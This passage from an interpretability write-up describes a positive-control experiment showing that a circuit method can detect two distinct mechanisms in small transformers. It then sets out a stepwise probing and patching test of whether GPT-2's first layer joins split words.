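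Finding no specialisation is informative only if the method would detect specialisation that existed. To test this, Bayat Makou and colleagues built a positive control, a case where they knew the model used two different mechanisms. They trained ten four-layer transformers on prompts that began with one of two cues. After one cue, the model had to copy the token that had followed an earlier occurrence of the query. After the other, it had to ignore the rest of the prompt and answer from a table it had memorised in training.

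Seven models learned both rules. The researchers then removed either the attention heads or the MLPs from every layer except the bottom one. In six of the models, removing the heads harmed copying but not the memorised answers, and removing the MLPs did the reverse. This confirmed that the rules used different components before the researchers applied the circuit method.

| | Share of connections in common | How well extra connections transferred |
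|---|---|---|
| Different rules in the six small models | 21% | −6% |
| Different token frequencies in the five Pythia models | 37–76% | 81–97% |

The transfer figure is the connections' average benefit in the other conditions divided by their benefit in their own condition. It is slightly negative for the two rules, so connections that helped with one rule didn't help with the other. The method can therefore detect specialisation this clear. However, copying and looking up a memorised answer rely on very different parts of a transformer, and subtler specialisation might be harder to detect.

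### Testing the claim that layer 1 joins split words

Kamoda and colleagues found that heads in the first layer of small GPT-2 match pieces of split words, such as "sap" and "iens". This makes it plausible that the first layer joins split words, but a head can attend to the right piece without the layer producing a representation of the whole word.

A better test would use real words, "sap" + "iens" and "Liber" + "tarian", and the false combinations "sap" + "tarian" and "Liber" + "iens". If the layer merely brought both pieces to the same position, the activation would be a sum:

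activation = contribution of the first piece + contribution of the second piece

Each piece occurs once in a real word and once in a false one, so the two groups have the same total. No linear probe could then score both real words above both false ones. To make that possible, the layer has to respond to the combination. With many such sets of words, the researcher could make the following checks in order:

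1. **Compare the layer's input with its output.** The probe should fail on the embeddings and succeed after layer 1. If it already succeeds on the input, something other than layer 1 explains the result.
2. **Check for memorisation.** Train the same probe on arbitrary labels for the combinations. If it does almost as well in new sentences, it may have memorised the combinations. It should also recognise real words that were not in its training data.
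3. **Randomise layer 1.** Keep the trained embeddings and draw new weights of the same size several times. A random MLP also responds to combinations, so the trained layer has to do clearly better than the random ones.
4. **Repeat the test on separately trained models.** The exact heads can vary between runs, as they do for induction heads, but the claim is about the layer.
5. **Change what the layer adds.** "Sapiens" and "Aliens" both end in "iens". At that token, replace layer 1's output for "sapiens" with its output for "Aliens", and see whether the next predictions move towards those that follow "Aliens". Later layers might still read "sap" from the previous position, so repeat the test with that route blocked. Making the same exchange in other layers shows whether they share the job.
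6. **Use a positive control.** Train a small model in which only layer 3 can attend to earlier tokens. Any joining has to happen there or later, so the method is unreliable if it still points to layer 1.
7. **Try different kinds of words.** If names and technical terms seem to use different heads, test whether those heads can do each other's work before concluding that the layer has two mechanisms.
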